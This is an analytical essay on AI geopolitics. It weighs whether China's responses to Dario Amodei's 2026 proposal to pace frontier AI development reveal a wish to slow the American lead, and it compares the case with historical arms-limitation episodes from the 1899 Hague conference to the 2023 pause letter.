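In the second step, American companies were to slow down by no more than their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise those projects would pull ahead. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes this passage and Amodei's warning that, if they did, China could "militarily dominate democracies". To protect the lead, Amodei wanted tight chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and better security at American labs. But he wrote that worldwide pacing would require cooperation with China.

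Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied within hours that "Dario is right", and Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. Politicians were less keen. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes mixed reactions among policymakers around the world. On 13 September Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Two days later House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

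### What the Chinese ministries attacked

China's foreign ministry responded on 14 September, the day after Trump did. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", a remark Stan found in the state-run *Global Times*. Stan points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy.

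None of these reported remarks is about whether AI should develop more slowly. According to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Guo was asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. The same newspaper had earlier presented his answer as a response to the whole "slow down" narrative, a broader reading than his words support. The ministries clearly rejected the idea that China is a danger others must contain. They may well have rejected slower development too, but they didn't say so.

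Officials had published a version of this objection before Amodei wrote. The conditions that CCTV set out around the beginning of September included distinguishing real security threats from mere technological competition. Amodei's plan deliberately combined the two, since he wanted to use the American lead to make time for safety work. If the ministry meant what CCTV had said, it would have objected to the plan regardless of its view on the speed of AI development.

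Other Chinese figures were more open to cooperation, though not to a slowdown. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing on 15 September that AI was an area where "we should go ahead and build up" dialogue, because the need for cooperation was growing. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) presents him as one of several people with ties to the Chinese government who see coordination as helpful. Cui is retired, so he can explore ideas that the government hasn't adopted, but his remarks were in line with the dialogue that Beijing had announced in May. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Qi that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies in particular had to coordinate, though he said this in an article devoted to attacking the American proposal.

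The two sides also partly agreed on the dangers. The September edition of TC260's safety framework, published the same week, covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models and recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI). Those are close to the two things that had alarmed Amodei. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia University, said there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). In the same article, Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia said China was nonetheless "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies. He said Beijing regards AI as a core part of its sovereignty and does not want to risk it after years of narrowing the gap.

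### How much the refusal counts

Whether China would have gained from Amodei's plan depends on how much of it took effect. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that China is eight months behind and both countries gain 14 points a year. If American companies halved their speed and China carried on, China would draw level after 16 months. American companies would by then have lost eight months of progress, their whole lead, which is the most Amodei would allow. Tighter controls would cancel China's gain only if they slowed China by as much as American companies had slowed, or 7 points a year. They could do that if learning from American models supplies 58 percent of Chinese progress, since losing all of it would slow China by about 8 points a year. But distillation is only one way of learning from those models, and a crackdown probably wouldn't stop even that completely.

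So a government that cared only about catching up had some reason to want the second step, which is why Leavy could call the plan a gift to China. Such a government could have welcomed restraint by American companies while condemning the chip controls. Better still, it could have promised to slow down in return, because a leader is more willing to pause when it expects its rival to pause too. In the replies the press reported, Chinese officials did neither. If China wants the leader slowed, this omission is harder to explain than the hostility.

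Even so, a government that did want America to slow down could have had good reasons to reply the same way. Amodei's proposal included terms that China was bound to hate. Besides the export controls, he wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". The lead also set only a maximum for the slowdown, and American companies might have slowed down by much less. Some analysts already regard export controls as a way for Washington to slow China alone. On that view, China would be accepting a second limit while the first was tightened.

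Beijing also had no offer to accept. Anthropic cannot sign an international agreement or lift an export control, and President Trump had dismissed the idea by the time Guo spoke. Chinese support would probably also have hurt the proposal in Washington, where Trump was already warning that regulation would help China. A calculating government might therefore have kept quiet and hoped that American companies would slow down anyway. It would have had less reason to attack them, unless it thought Chinese hostility would make the plan more popular with Americans, which seems too convoluted to be likely.

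The third step would have bound China as well. A self-interested trailing power might want America to slow down but refuse any deal that slowed its own labs. China's refusal of a mutual limit therefore fits this version of the trailing-power reading quite well, though its silence about American restraint fits badly.

Some invented numbers can illustrate how much weight China's reaction deserves as evidence. Suppose a government eager to slow the United States would have reacted as China did 60 percent of the time, and a government with no such aim 90 percent of the time, a likelihood ratio of 2 to 3. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then lower the probability that China was eager to slow the United States from 50 percent to 40. A much larger change would require believing that a government with that aim would almost certainly have tried to encourage the Americans.

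### Goldstein and Salib's remedy for permanent second place

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, would expect a country offered permanent second place to refuse, as China did. Their paper, subtitled *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, proposes using the threat of throttling to get a deal under which both the United States and China slow down.

Amodei wants to use American power over Chinese AI, and so do Goldstein and Salib, but in a different way. A threat gives the other side a reason to agree only if agreeing removes the threat. Under Amodei's plan, the export controls stay in place whether or not China cooperates, so they slow China without giving it a reason to sign. If the United States instead held back some restrictions while China kept to an agreement, China would lose something by breaking it.

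The model of Roussel and colleagues, in which the laggard wants to break a mutual pause, suggests how severe the threat would have to be. In their example with a gap of 0.1, the laggard's payoff is 0.27 if both sides pause and 0.44 if it races while the leader pauses. Throttling would have to reduce the payoff from cheating by at least 0.17, by cutting a cheating laggard's chance of winning from 62 percent to about 38 percent. It would also have to work quickly, and chip controls act slowly on a country that has already stockpiled chips, so the United States would need good inspection as well as a credible threat.

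Beijing might respond to throttling by acting more dangerously. Bauschard argues in *The Race to What?* (2026) that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. A threat that Washington offers to withdraw in return for a deal is less provocative than a permanent policy of staying ahead, but only if Beijing believes the offer.

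McGuire would worry instead that rewarding pacing with relief from restrictions would let China trade safety cooperation for technology, which he thinks it wanted all along. But if China accepted inspected limits on its own labs, its cooperation would not be a pretext, because it would be giving Washington something Washington also wants in return for the chips. The danger is that China would use the relief to build up computing power and then leave the agreement in a stronger position than when it joined.

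### The leader's motives, as Chinese state media see them

Chinese commentators explained the American proposal much as American critics explain Chinese diplomacy. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told Qi that when staying ahead gets harder, "you want everyone else to slow down". He thought American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved. He predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running."

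The *Global Times* makes the fullest case for this view in its investigation, arguing that a company that believed in a slowdown would act accordingly and listing what Anthropic was doing instead. Anthropic had signed computing power deals worth $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale, and had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. It was preparing what could be the largest stock market flotation in history, and Amodei published his essay the day after those plans became public. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, suggested that talk of responsible pacing would give Anthropic a flattering explanation if its revenue growth weakened. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra days before endorsing the slowdown.

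Other Chinese analysts focused on the rules. Liu Dian of Fudan University said that big companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests more easily than small ones, so the rules would slow competitors more than leaders. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes directly with Chinese open-source models. Some Americans made similar complaints. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was writing rules for its own benefit. Shultz, who supports outside evaluators, thinks distillation as Amodei describes it is more a commercial problem for Anthropic than a threat to national security.

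This is the trailing-power reading with the countries reversed, and it needs the same kind of premises: that the limit would help the side proposing it, that the proposers believe it would, and that they made the proposal for that reason.

The Chinese version has much better evidence for the second premise. Dodge and Hochberg cite no Chinese document for the motive they attribute to Beijing, but Amodei said outright that he wanted to preserve the American lead. *2028*, a paper Anthropic published earlier that year, said the main task was "to avoid squandering our advantage" over China.

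The first premise is weaker. If China doesn't join, a slowdown by American companies uses up their lead. Chip controls might extend it, but Washington could tighten them without a slowdown, and Anthropic was asking for tighter controls before Amodei asked for slower progress. The goal of staying ahead of China therefore explains the chip policy but not the proposed slowdown. If Amodei cared only about the lead, he should have asked for the controls and told American companies to go as fast as they could, which is roughly what Dodge and Hochberg recommend.

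Commercial motives are part of the explanation, since an established company could gain from rules that burdened smaller American rivals even if the country's lead over China shrank. But they don't easily explain who supported the proposal. Employees of several competing companies signed the July statement, including the chief scientists of Meta, whose frontier models Shultz doubts are significant enough, and of Thinking Machines, a smaller company. If the purpose were to freeze the ranking, companies trailing the American leader would have reason to oppose it. Chinese commentators also say little about the incident at Hugging Face, which embarrassed the industry and gave its employees reason to worry.

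The timing doesn't show whether the American companies spoke up in September out of fear of AI or out of self-interest. Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their dangers, and that he changed his mind over the summer of 2026. Chinese open-weight models were also approaching the American frontier that summer, which would have given anyone worried about Chinese competition a reason to call for a slowdown. According to Qi, Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent.

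A bigger weakness is that Qi's experts say both the American companies calling for a slowdown and the officials refusing one want to contain China. If both explanations are accepted, no American position on a slowdown could count as evidence against that motive. Americans do something similar when they treat a Chinese call for cooperation as a trick and a Chinese refusal as proof that China is racing. Zhou accused Americans of assuming that other countries would treat them as they would treat others, and the charge applies to the Chinese side too.

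### The November sequel and what the companies gave up

In mid-September the *Global Times* had a strong point about costs. Amodei's essay was mostly what economists call cheap talk, which requires no sacrifice from the speaker and can be used by sincere and insincere people alike. A costly signal, by contrast, is an act that requires too much sacrifice for an insincere party to imitate. The outside evaluators were a real commitment, but they did not slow down any model.

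That changed a little on 30 November, when Amodei published a sequel. Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay concerned pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, which would not start before January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic also said it would try a 14-day waiting period before using a new model to improve later ones. Amodei proposed legislation with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and a power to block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

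These measures would set the companies back less than they seem to. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates their effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. All the figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and the figures for the waiting periods assume that companies keep observing them throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
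|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pre-training, while other research continues | Anthropic has adopted it | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day waiting period | Anthropic is trying it | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Amodei proposes it as law | About 2 months later for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

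Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the first delay. Even so, two or three days is only about 1 percent of the eight-month lead that McGuire gives the United States. Ma was wrong that no company would slow down at all, but so far he has been nearly right. Lifland wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious. To send that signal, the companies would have to give up much more than two or three days.

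Amodei's announcement of the delay weakens the theory that the whole campaign was about Anthropic's flotation, because the company had already gone public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. A listed company still benefits from a reputation for responsibility, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, fairly describes Anthropic as a company that sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against its own interests.

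Amodei said less about China this time, but his position had not changed. He again wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed the hotline for AI incidents that the two governments had agreed to in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first, one of his reasons for opposing a pause. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei backed three bills on chip controls and argued that America was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

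Lifland complains that Amodei seems to think domestic measures could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows, so a deal with China is probably necessary. If he is right, Amodei's combination of pacing and permanent controls has a serious flaw, because it gives China little reason to agree to that deal.

### What the episode means for each version

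The episode is moderate evidence against the claim that China's calls are meant to slow the leader. The most prominent people in American AI proposed a slowdown, and Chinese officials passed up an easy opportunity to encourage it. The evidence is slightly stronger against Dodge and Hochberg's version, in which China signs a treaty and then cheats, because a government with that plan should have treated Amodei's third step as an opening for negotiations. But Amodei insisted on verification, and a government that intended to cheat might have preferred to wait for a proposal with weaker checks.

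McGuire's version fits China's answer better. He would have predicted that China would refuse limits and complain about technology, and the commerce ministry's remark about hegemony is close to what he describes. But neither ministry offered, in its published remarks, to discuss pacing in return for chips. Such an offer would have distinguished his explanation from simple resentment of the controls. A government that feared AI but did not want Americans to use that fear against it could have given the same answers.

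A better test would need the American government itself to offer to limit both countries' labs and to relax some controls for as long as China complied. If China mainly wanted chips, it would bargain hard over the controls and resist inspection of its own labs, whereas if it mainly feared AI, it should be willing to accept inspection even for modest relief. Goldstein and Salib's proposal is fairly close to such an offer, but as of early December nobody in the Trump administration had made it.

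## Earlier cases of leaders and trailing powers proposing limits

Leading powers proposed several of the well-known limits on powerful technologies, usually on terms that suited them. In one famous case, a trailing power made the proposal. People who see a Chinese call for AI restraint as a sign of weakness assume that the side that is behind is generally the one that asks for limits. If so, trailing powers should have proposed most of the well-known limits.

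### Russia and the Hague conference, 1899

On 24 August 1898 the Russian foreign minister, Count Muraviev, told the ambassadors in St Petersburg that Tsar Nicholas II wanted an international conference to halt the growth of armaments. Governments immediately asked what Russia stood to gain. The historian Geoffrey Best, in *Peace conferences and the century of total war*, gives the two usual answers. Russia was trying to modernise its industry, so the arms race hurt it more than it hurt its main enemies, Germany and Austria-Hungary. Austria was also equipping its army with new artillery that Russia did not want to pay to match. *The Collapse of the Long Peace* (Menon, 2012), a popular account that cites the historian Dan Morrill, adds that Russia was expanding in the Far East and could not afford modern rapid-fire guns as well.

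The most detailed story about the motive became public nine years later. *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907), published in New Zealand's Wairarapa Age, summarises a report by the St Petersburg correspondent of London's Daily Telegraph. According to the report, the war minister, General Kuropatkin, pointed out at Easter 1898 that Germany and France had finished re-equipping their artillery and that Russia and Austria now faced the same expense. If both bought the guns, they would be poorer and no stronger against each other, so he suggested that they agree not to. The finance minister, Sergei Witte, objected that Austria would refuse and that the offer would make Russia look short of money. He suggested asking all the powers to economise instead, and a council of ministers approved a circular making that request.

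In Best's account, Austria was pulling ahead of Russia, but in the Telegraph's the two were equally behind and Kuropatkin wanted both to stay there. That would have saved money without slowing any leader. The Telegraph's story is weaker evidence than minutes of the council would be, because its correspondent was a friend of Witte's and the story flatters Witte. But Witte's objection is a good one whoever first made it. A trailing power that calls for restraint reveals its weakness, so it has a reason to keep quiet.

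In other accounts, the tsar had a more idealistic motive. Hucker (2015), in *British Peace Activism and ‘New’ Diplomacy*, traces the invitation to a book by Ivan Bloch, who argued that the next great war would be long and would bankrupt the countries that fought it. Best accepts that Bloch may have influenced the tsar, and cites a report that Witte probably gave him the book. If so, the idealistic motive also came through the finance minister. Best concludes that the tsar's motives were mixed, but admits that he is guessing because there is not enough evidence.

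In *Reasons and prerequisites for the Russian initiative* (2025), the Russian historians Nikolaev and Pavlova object to the cynical account. They blame the Bolsheviks for dismissing the tsar's peacemaking as two-faced, and they credit Russia with helping to found modern international law. But they say Russia's position was getting worse because its economy was falling behind those of Britain, France, Germany and the United States. They also report that Tolstoy considered the initiative hypocritical. Both camps accept that Russia was weak but disagree about how much its weakness explains.

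Russia's second circular, reproduced in Econlib's *Part III, Note A, The Czar and Disarmament*, proposed that for a fixed period no country would increase its forces or military budget, or introduce new firearms or more powerful gunpowder. Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, stresses that Russia did not mean to reduce existing forces or upset the balance of power. Russia had every reason to expect to fall further behind without such a freeze. The value of the weapons ban to Russia would have depended on the definition of "new". If it meant more advanced than anything in use anywhere, Russia could have taken its time copying the German guns. If it meant new to each army, Russia would have had to keep its old ones.

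The powers that were ahead saw Russia's proposal as a trick. Kaiser Wilhelm II thought Russia could not keep up, and said he would attend the conference but "keep my dagger at my side during the waltz". Hucker reports that the British War Office feared it was a ruse to weaken the British navy until a coalition of other powers could challenge it. When the cost of weapons drew complaints at the conference, German delegates replied that Germany could afford them. The delegates as a whole agreed only that limiting military budgets was "extremely desirable". According to the encyclopedia entry *Hague Conferences*, even the Russians showed little willingness to limit arms there.

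Russia's later behaviour complicates the case, because falling further behind after 1899 made it less interested in restraint. By the second Hague conference, in 1907, Japan had destroyed much of the Russian fleet and Russia had been through a revolution. Yet, as Menon notes, the tsar was no longer talking about disarmament. A freeze would now have locked in Russia's losses. The country that wanted to discuss limits was Britain, which had the strongest navy and had just launched HMS Dreadnought, the most advanced battleship in the world.

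### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and American officials disagreed about how long that would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, had predicted in 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, usually said twenty (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

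President Truman's delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the American proposal to a United Nations commission on 14 June. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after what his speech called "an adequate system for control" was working (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

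The plan would have bound every country, but not at the same time. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that it began with a survey of Soviet resources, when the Americans would have revealed little in return. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could have abandoned the process partway through and lost almost nothing. If the plan had succeeded, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, while a Soviet Union that complied would have stopped its work before learning how.

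The Americans behind the plan wanted different things. Baruch had adapted an earlier report by a State Department committee and its scientific consultants, who by Zaidi and Dafoe's account sincerely believed that international control could work. They wanted to spread atomic plants across several countries so that no country would gain much if the system collapsed. Baruch and his associates preferred no deal, which they thought would leave America dominant for decades. Some officials mainly hoped that the Soviet Union would be blamed for a failure. Truman chose Baruch because he trusted him to defend American interests, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Washington also had a defensive motive. OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, explains that it did not want to give up the bomb without reliable controls because American troops were going home while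 Soviet troops remained in Europe.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Only the United States had any at the time. Each country would have punished violations under its own laws. Zaidi and Dafoe write that historians believe Moscow made the offer as propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. Stalin had ordered a crash effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Stalin did not approve adding international inspection to the Soviet position until November 1946, after a scientific adviser had warned that the delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether.

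Gromyko's proposal is a better example of a trailing power's strategy than anything Russia did in 1899. It would have disarmed the United States first, with weak checks, while the Soviet Union secretly worked on its own bomb. Dodge and Hochberg suspect China of wanting a similar arrangement. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accused the Americans of trying to preserve their monopoly, and that accusation also had some merit.

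The commission approved the American proposals at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on bombs throughout the negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

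### The Washington naval conference, 1921–22

Britain had the world's largest navy after the First World War, but the United States was building ships fast enough to equal or overtake it. Japan was third, with a fleet about three-fifths the size of the American one. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 large warships that were built or under construction, including 30 American ones.

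The resulting treaty stopped most construction of such ships for ten years and fixed the tonnage of the American, British and Japanese battle fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted lower limits. The United States kept its lead over Japan and gained equality with Britain without having to pay for the building programme, which Congress was reluctant to fund. The American delegation knew how far it could push Japan because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its negotiators.

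Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage and settled for 60, along with a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted third place because he thought Japan would do even worse in an unlimited race against American industry. Goldstein and Salib doubt that China would agree to permanent second place, but Japan's decision shows that a trailing power may accept such a position if it expects to fall further behind otherwise.

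The treaty's limits on battleships held until the end of 1936 and fixed the American lead for fourteen years, though the navies competed in building cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not restrict. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio from the start, and their resentment was one reason Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

### Biological weapons and recombinant DNA

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. The United States had been developing these weapons since the Second World War and had one of the world's most advanced programmes. American intelligence knew little about the Soviet programme, so it is hard to say how far ahead the United States was.

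The decision bound only the United States, and Nixon did not wait for other countries to match it. He gave up little, because American commanders had nuclear weapons and saw limited military use for germs. Biological weapons were also cheap compared with nuclear ones, so a general taboo would help to keep weaker countries from acquiring a deterrent. Best observes that the weapons governments have banned universally are those that the major powers "could persuade themselves they could do without". Nixon's decision helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 without any system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. The R Street Institute cites the case as a warning for that reason, although the limit had been proposed by the leading power and not by the country that cheated.

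Scientists led the pause on recombinant DNA research. In the early 1970s, American laboratories developed ways to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. They were ahead, but probably not by much, because they published their methods. In July 1974, eleven American scientists, under the biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had done some of the founding work, so the request applied to the researchers who were furthest ahead.

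They had something to gain apart from safety, since by writing their own rules they might avoid stricter ones from politicians. Laboratories in the United States and abroad seem to have kept to the pause until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where the participants agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that depended on the risk. In 1976 the American government issued guidelines, and Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique. The leaders kept their lead, but they had given up only a few types of experiment for about seven months, with little money yet at stake and no military rival to worry about.

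### The pause letter and Bletchley, 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to one quickly. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier, and no other company had a better public model. Chinese labs were probably a year or more behind. In practice the pause would have bound OpenAI and the few other companies able to train a more powerful system soon, almost all of them American. Other labs could have kept training better models until they reached GPT-4's level.

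Elon Musk fits the trailing-power reading well. He had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and was setting up a rival company, xAI, when he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. But more than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who were not competing to build frontier models. No leading lab announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter.

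The Chinese government's silence is more informative. Western scientists had proposed a pause that would have stopped the American leaders and left Chinese labs free to catch up. Beijing could have endorsed it with little downside and quoted Americans in support, but it did not call for a pause in the Global AI Governance Initiative it issued seven months later. A government looking for ways to slow the United States would probably have used the letter, though Chinese officials may have thought the idea had already failed, or disliked a precedent that might bind them later.

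In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Britain had strong AI researchers, including those at Google DeepMind in London, but was well behind the United States overall. It stood to gain influence by hosting the summit. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on understanding the risks but accepted no limits on development. Some governments and companies also agreed that governments should help test new models before release, but China was not part of that agreement.

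The leader and the main trailing power therefore both joined a call for safety cooperation. Washington had tightened its chip controls two weeks before the summit, so signing the declaration did not require it to give up any of its lead. In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, China signed the closing statement, while the United States and Britain refused. The United States had changed its position under a new president while it was still ahead.

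### The cases compared

| Case | Who was ahead | Proposal | Whom it would have bound | What the proposer stood to gain | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague, 1899 | Germany and France in artillery; Britain at sea | Russia: freeze forces, budgets and new weapons | All the powers | Savings; a halt to its relative decline | A resolution without limits |
| Washington, 1921–22 | Britain in ships afloat, the US in ships being built; Japan at about 60 percent of the US | The US: scrap battleships and fix ratios | Five naval powers | Equality with Britain, a lasting lead over Japan, savings | Held until 1936 |
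| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The US, by what proved to be about four years | The US: international control first, disarmament last | All countries, with the US disarming last | Safety, with little risk to its monopoly | Deadlock and an arms race |
| Gromyko's reply, 1946 | As above | The Soviet Union: destroy all bombs within three months | In practice the US first | An end to the American monopoly | The same deadlock |
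| Biological weapons, 1969 | The US had an advanced programme; the gap was unknown | The US gave them up | The US alone | A taboo on cheap weapons it did not need | A treaty, then secret Soviet violations |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | American laboratories, probably by a little | Leading scientists: put off some experiments | Laboratories everywhere, by consent | Safety; control over their own rules | Laboratories complied; most work resumed with precautions |
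| Pause letter, 2023 | OpenAI; China a year or more behind | Scientists and some competitors: no training beyond GPT-4 for six months | A few labs, mostly American | Safety; for some signers, time to catch up | No lab announced a pause |
| Bletchley, 2023 | The US | Britain: cooperate on frontier risks | Nobody | Influence as host | More summits; the US refused to sign in 2025 |

Leaders proposed limits in 1921, 1946, 1969 and 1974, so laggards are not the only ones who ask for restraint. But three of those four proposals came from the American government, and each of the three would have protected an American advantage or given up something the United States hardly needed. They show that countries ahead can want limits, but not that they will put safety before power. The 1974 DNA pause, which was short, comes closest to a sacrifice by the leaders.

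The terms a country proposes are a better guide to its interests than its rank is. Russia wanted to freeze an arms race it was losing, while the United States in 1921 wanted to fix a ratio that favoured it. In 1946 the Soviet Union wanted disarmament before controls, and the United States wanted the reverse. If China's calls for AI restraint followed the same pattern, they should include terms that would slow American labs more than Chinese ones. The official texts mostly lack such terms, though they do include calls for open technology.

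### Why these cases cannot give a base rate

Counting the rows in the table does not show how often leaders propose limits compared with trailing powers. Historians remember these cases for being dramatic or successful, and the table includes several because a leader made the proposal. A base rate would also need to include all the occasions on which a leader or a trailing power could have proposed a limit and did not.

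The cases in the table can disprove a claim that something never happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. Suppose the laggard had proposed limits in 30 of 100 technological rivalries and the leader in 20. Laggards would then be one and a half times as likely as leaders to propose limits. But someone choosing eight famous examples from those 50 proposals could easily end up with six proposals by leaders, or with none.

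In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, denounced the treaty as a fraud that would preserve the three powers' nuclear monopoly. After its first test, in October 1964, it called for a world summit to ban nuclear weapons completely. As a trailing power, China had rejected a limit that would have kept it behind and then proposed one that would have removed the leaders' advantage. This supports the suspicion that China judges limits by how they affect its rank. It also suggests that being behind can make a country oppose restraint, as Tong Zhao argues about AI.

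It is often unclear which country is ahead. In 1899 Russia had a huge army with outdated guns, and in 1921 Britain had more ships while the United States had the bigger building programme. An analyst who already knows how a country behaved can usually find some measure on which it was behind. An analyst could do the same with China, which is not behind in every part of AI.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even a well-documented case like the Baruch Plan is a single observation, and one large shock could have changed its outcome. They recommend studying how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions instead of treating the outcome as the evidence. Russia is a useful case because it can be compared with itself. It proposed a freeze in 1899 and dropped the subject by 1907, after its position had worsened. But defeat, revolution and new ministers had also changed the country in between, so its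 military rank may not explain why it dropped the subject.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Warships were too big to hide, and the Washington treaty worked for years without inspectors. An AI training run can take place in a data centre that looks like any other, and the finished model is a file that someone can copy. Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences between AI and early nuclear technology. Private companies build most AI, while governments controlled nuclear research. AI is already valuable throughout the economy, while the commercial value of atomic energy was uncertain in 1946. The military benefit of more nuclear weapons levels off once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, but AI has no obvious point at which a bigger lead stops being useful. A government therefore has more to lose by limiting AI than it had by limiting nuclear weapons.

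AI also differs from battleships and bombs because a system that escaped control could harm the country that built it as well as its rivals. Those weapons threatened the other side, so a country that limited its own did so mostly to get its rival to do the same. Recombinant DNA is the closest match to AI in this respect, since an escaped microbe could have infected the scientists' own neighbours. But people who worry about losing control of AI still have to argue from smaller incidents and from theory, whereas everyone in 1946 had seen what happened to Hiroshima.

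AI also advances faster than diplomacy. Almost nine months passed between the tsar's invitation and the opening of the Hague conference, which is longer than McGuire's estimate of the US lead in AI. In 1921 a new battleship took years to build, so the ratio Hughes proposed was still roughly accurate when the delegates signed the treaty. In AI, the gap between the two countries could change before negotiators finished.

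The attempt to control uranium after the war is a closer parallel to today's chip controls. Groves worked to buy up the world's supply, and said in December 1945 that a trust the Americans had helped to set up controlled 97 percent of uranium output. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was an important reason he was confident that the Soviet Union would not get the bomb soon. His estimates persuaded Truman that the monopoly would last, which made a deal seem less necessary. Groves overestimated the lead by about sixteen years. Advanced chips are much harder to make than uranium is to find, so the current controls may well work better. But American officials who expect them to secure a long lead have the same reason to put off negotiating, and Groves's mistake gives them a reason to check their estimates.

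## How the size of the gap should change the reading

Estimates of the American lead in late 2026 range from about three months to about eight. The size of the lead matters for judging China's motives because a country that is far behind gives up little by asking everyone to stop at the frontier, while one that has nearly caught up would soon have to stop too.

### Measuring the American lead

The estimates use different methods. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) relies on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro tasks in hacking, programming, science, reasoning and mathematics, then worked out when American models had reached the same level. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a newer Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research organisation,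 combines many tests into one index.

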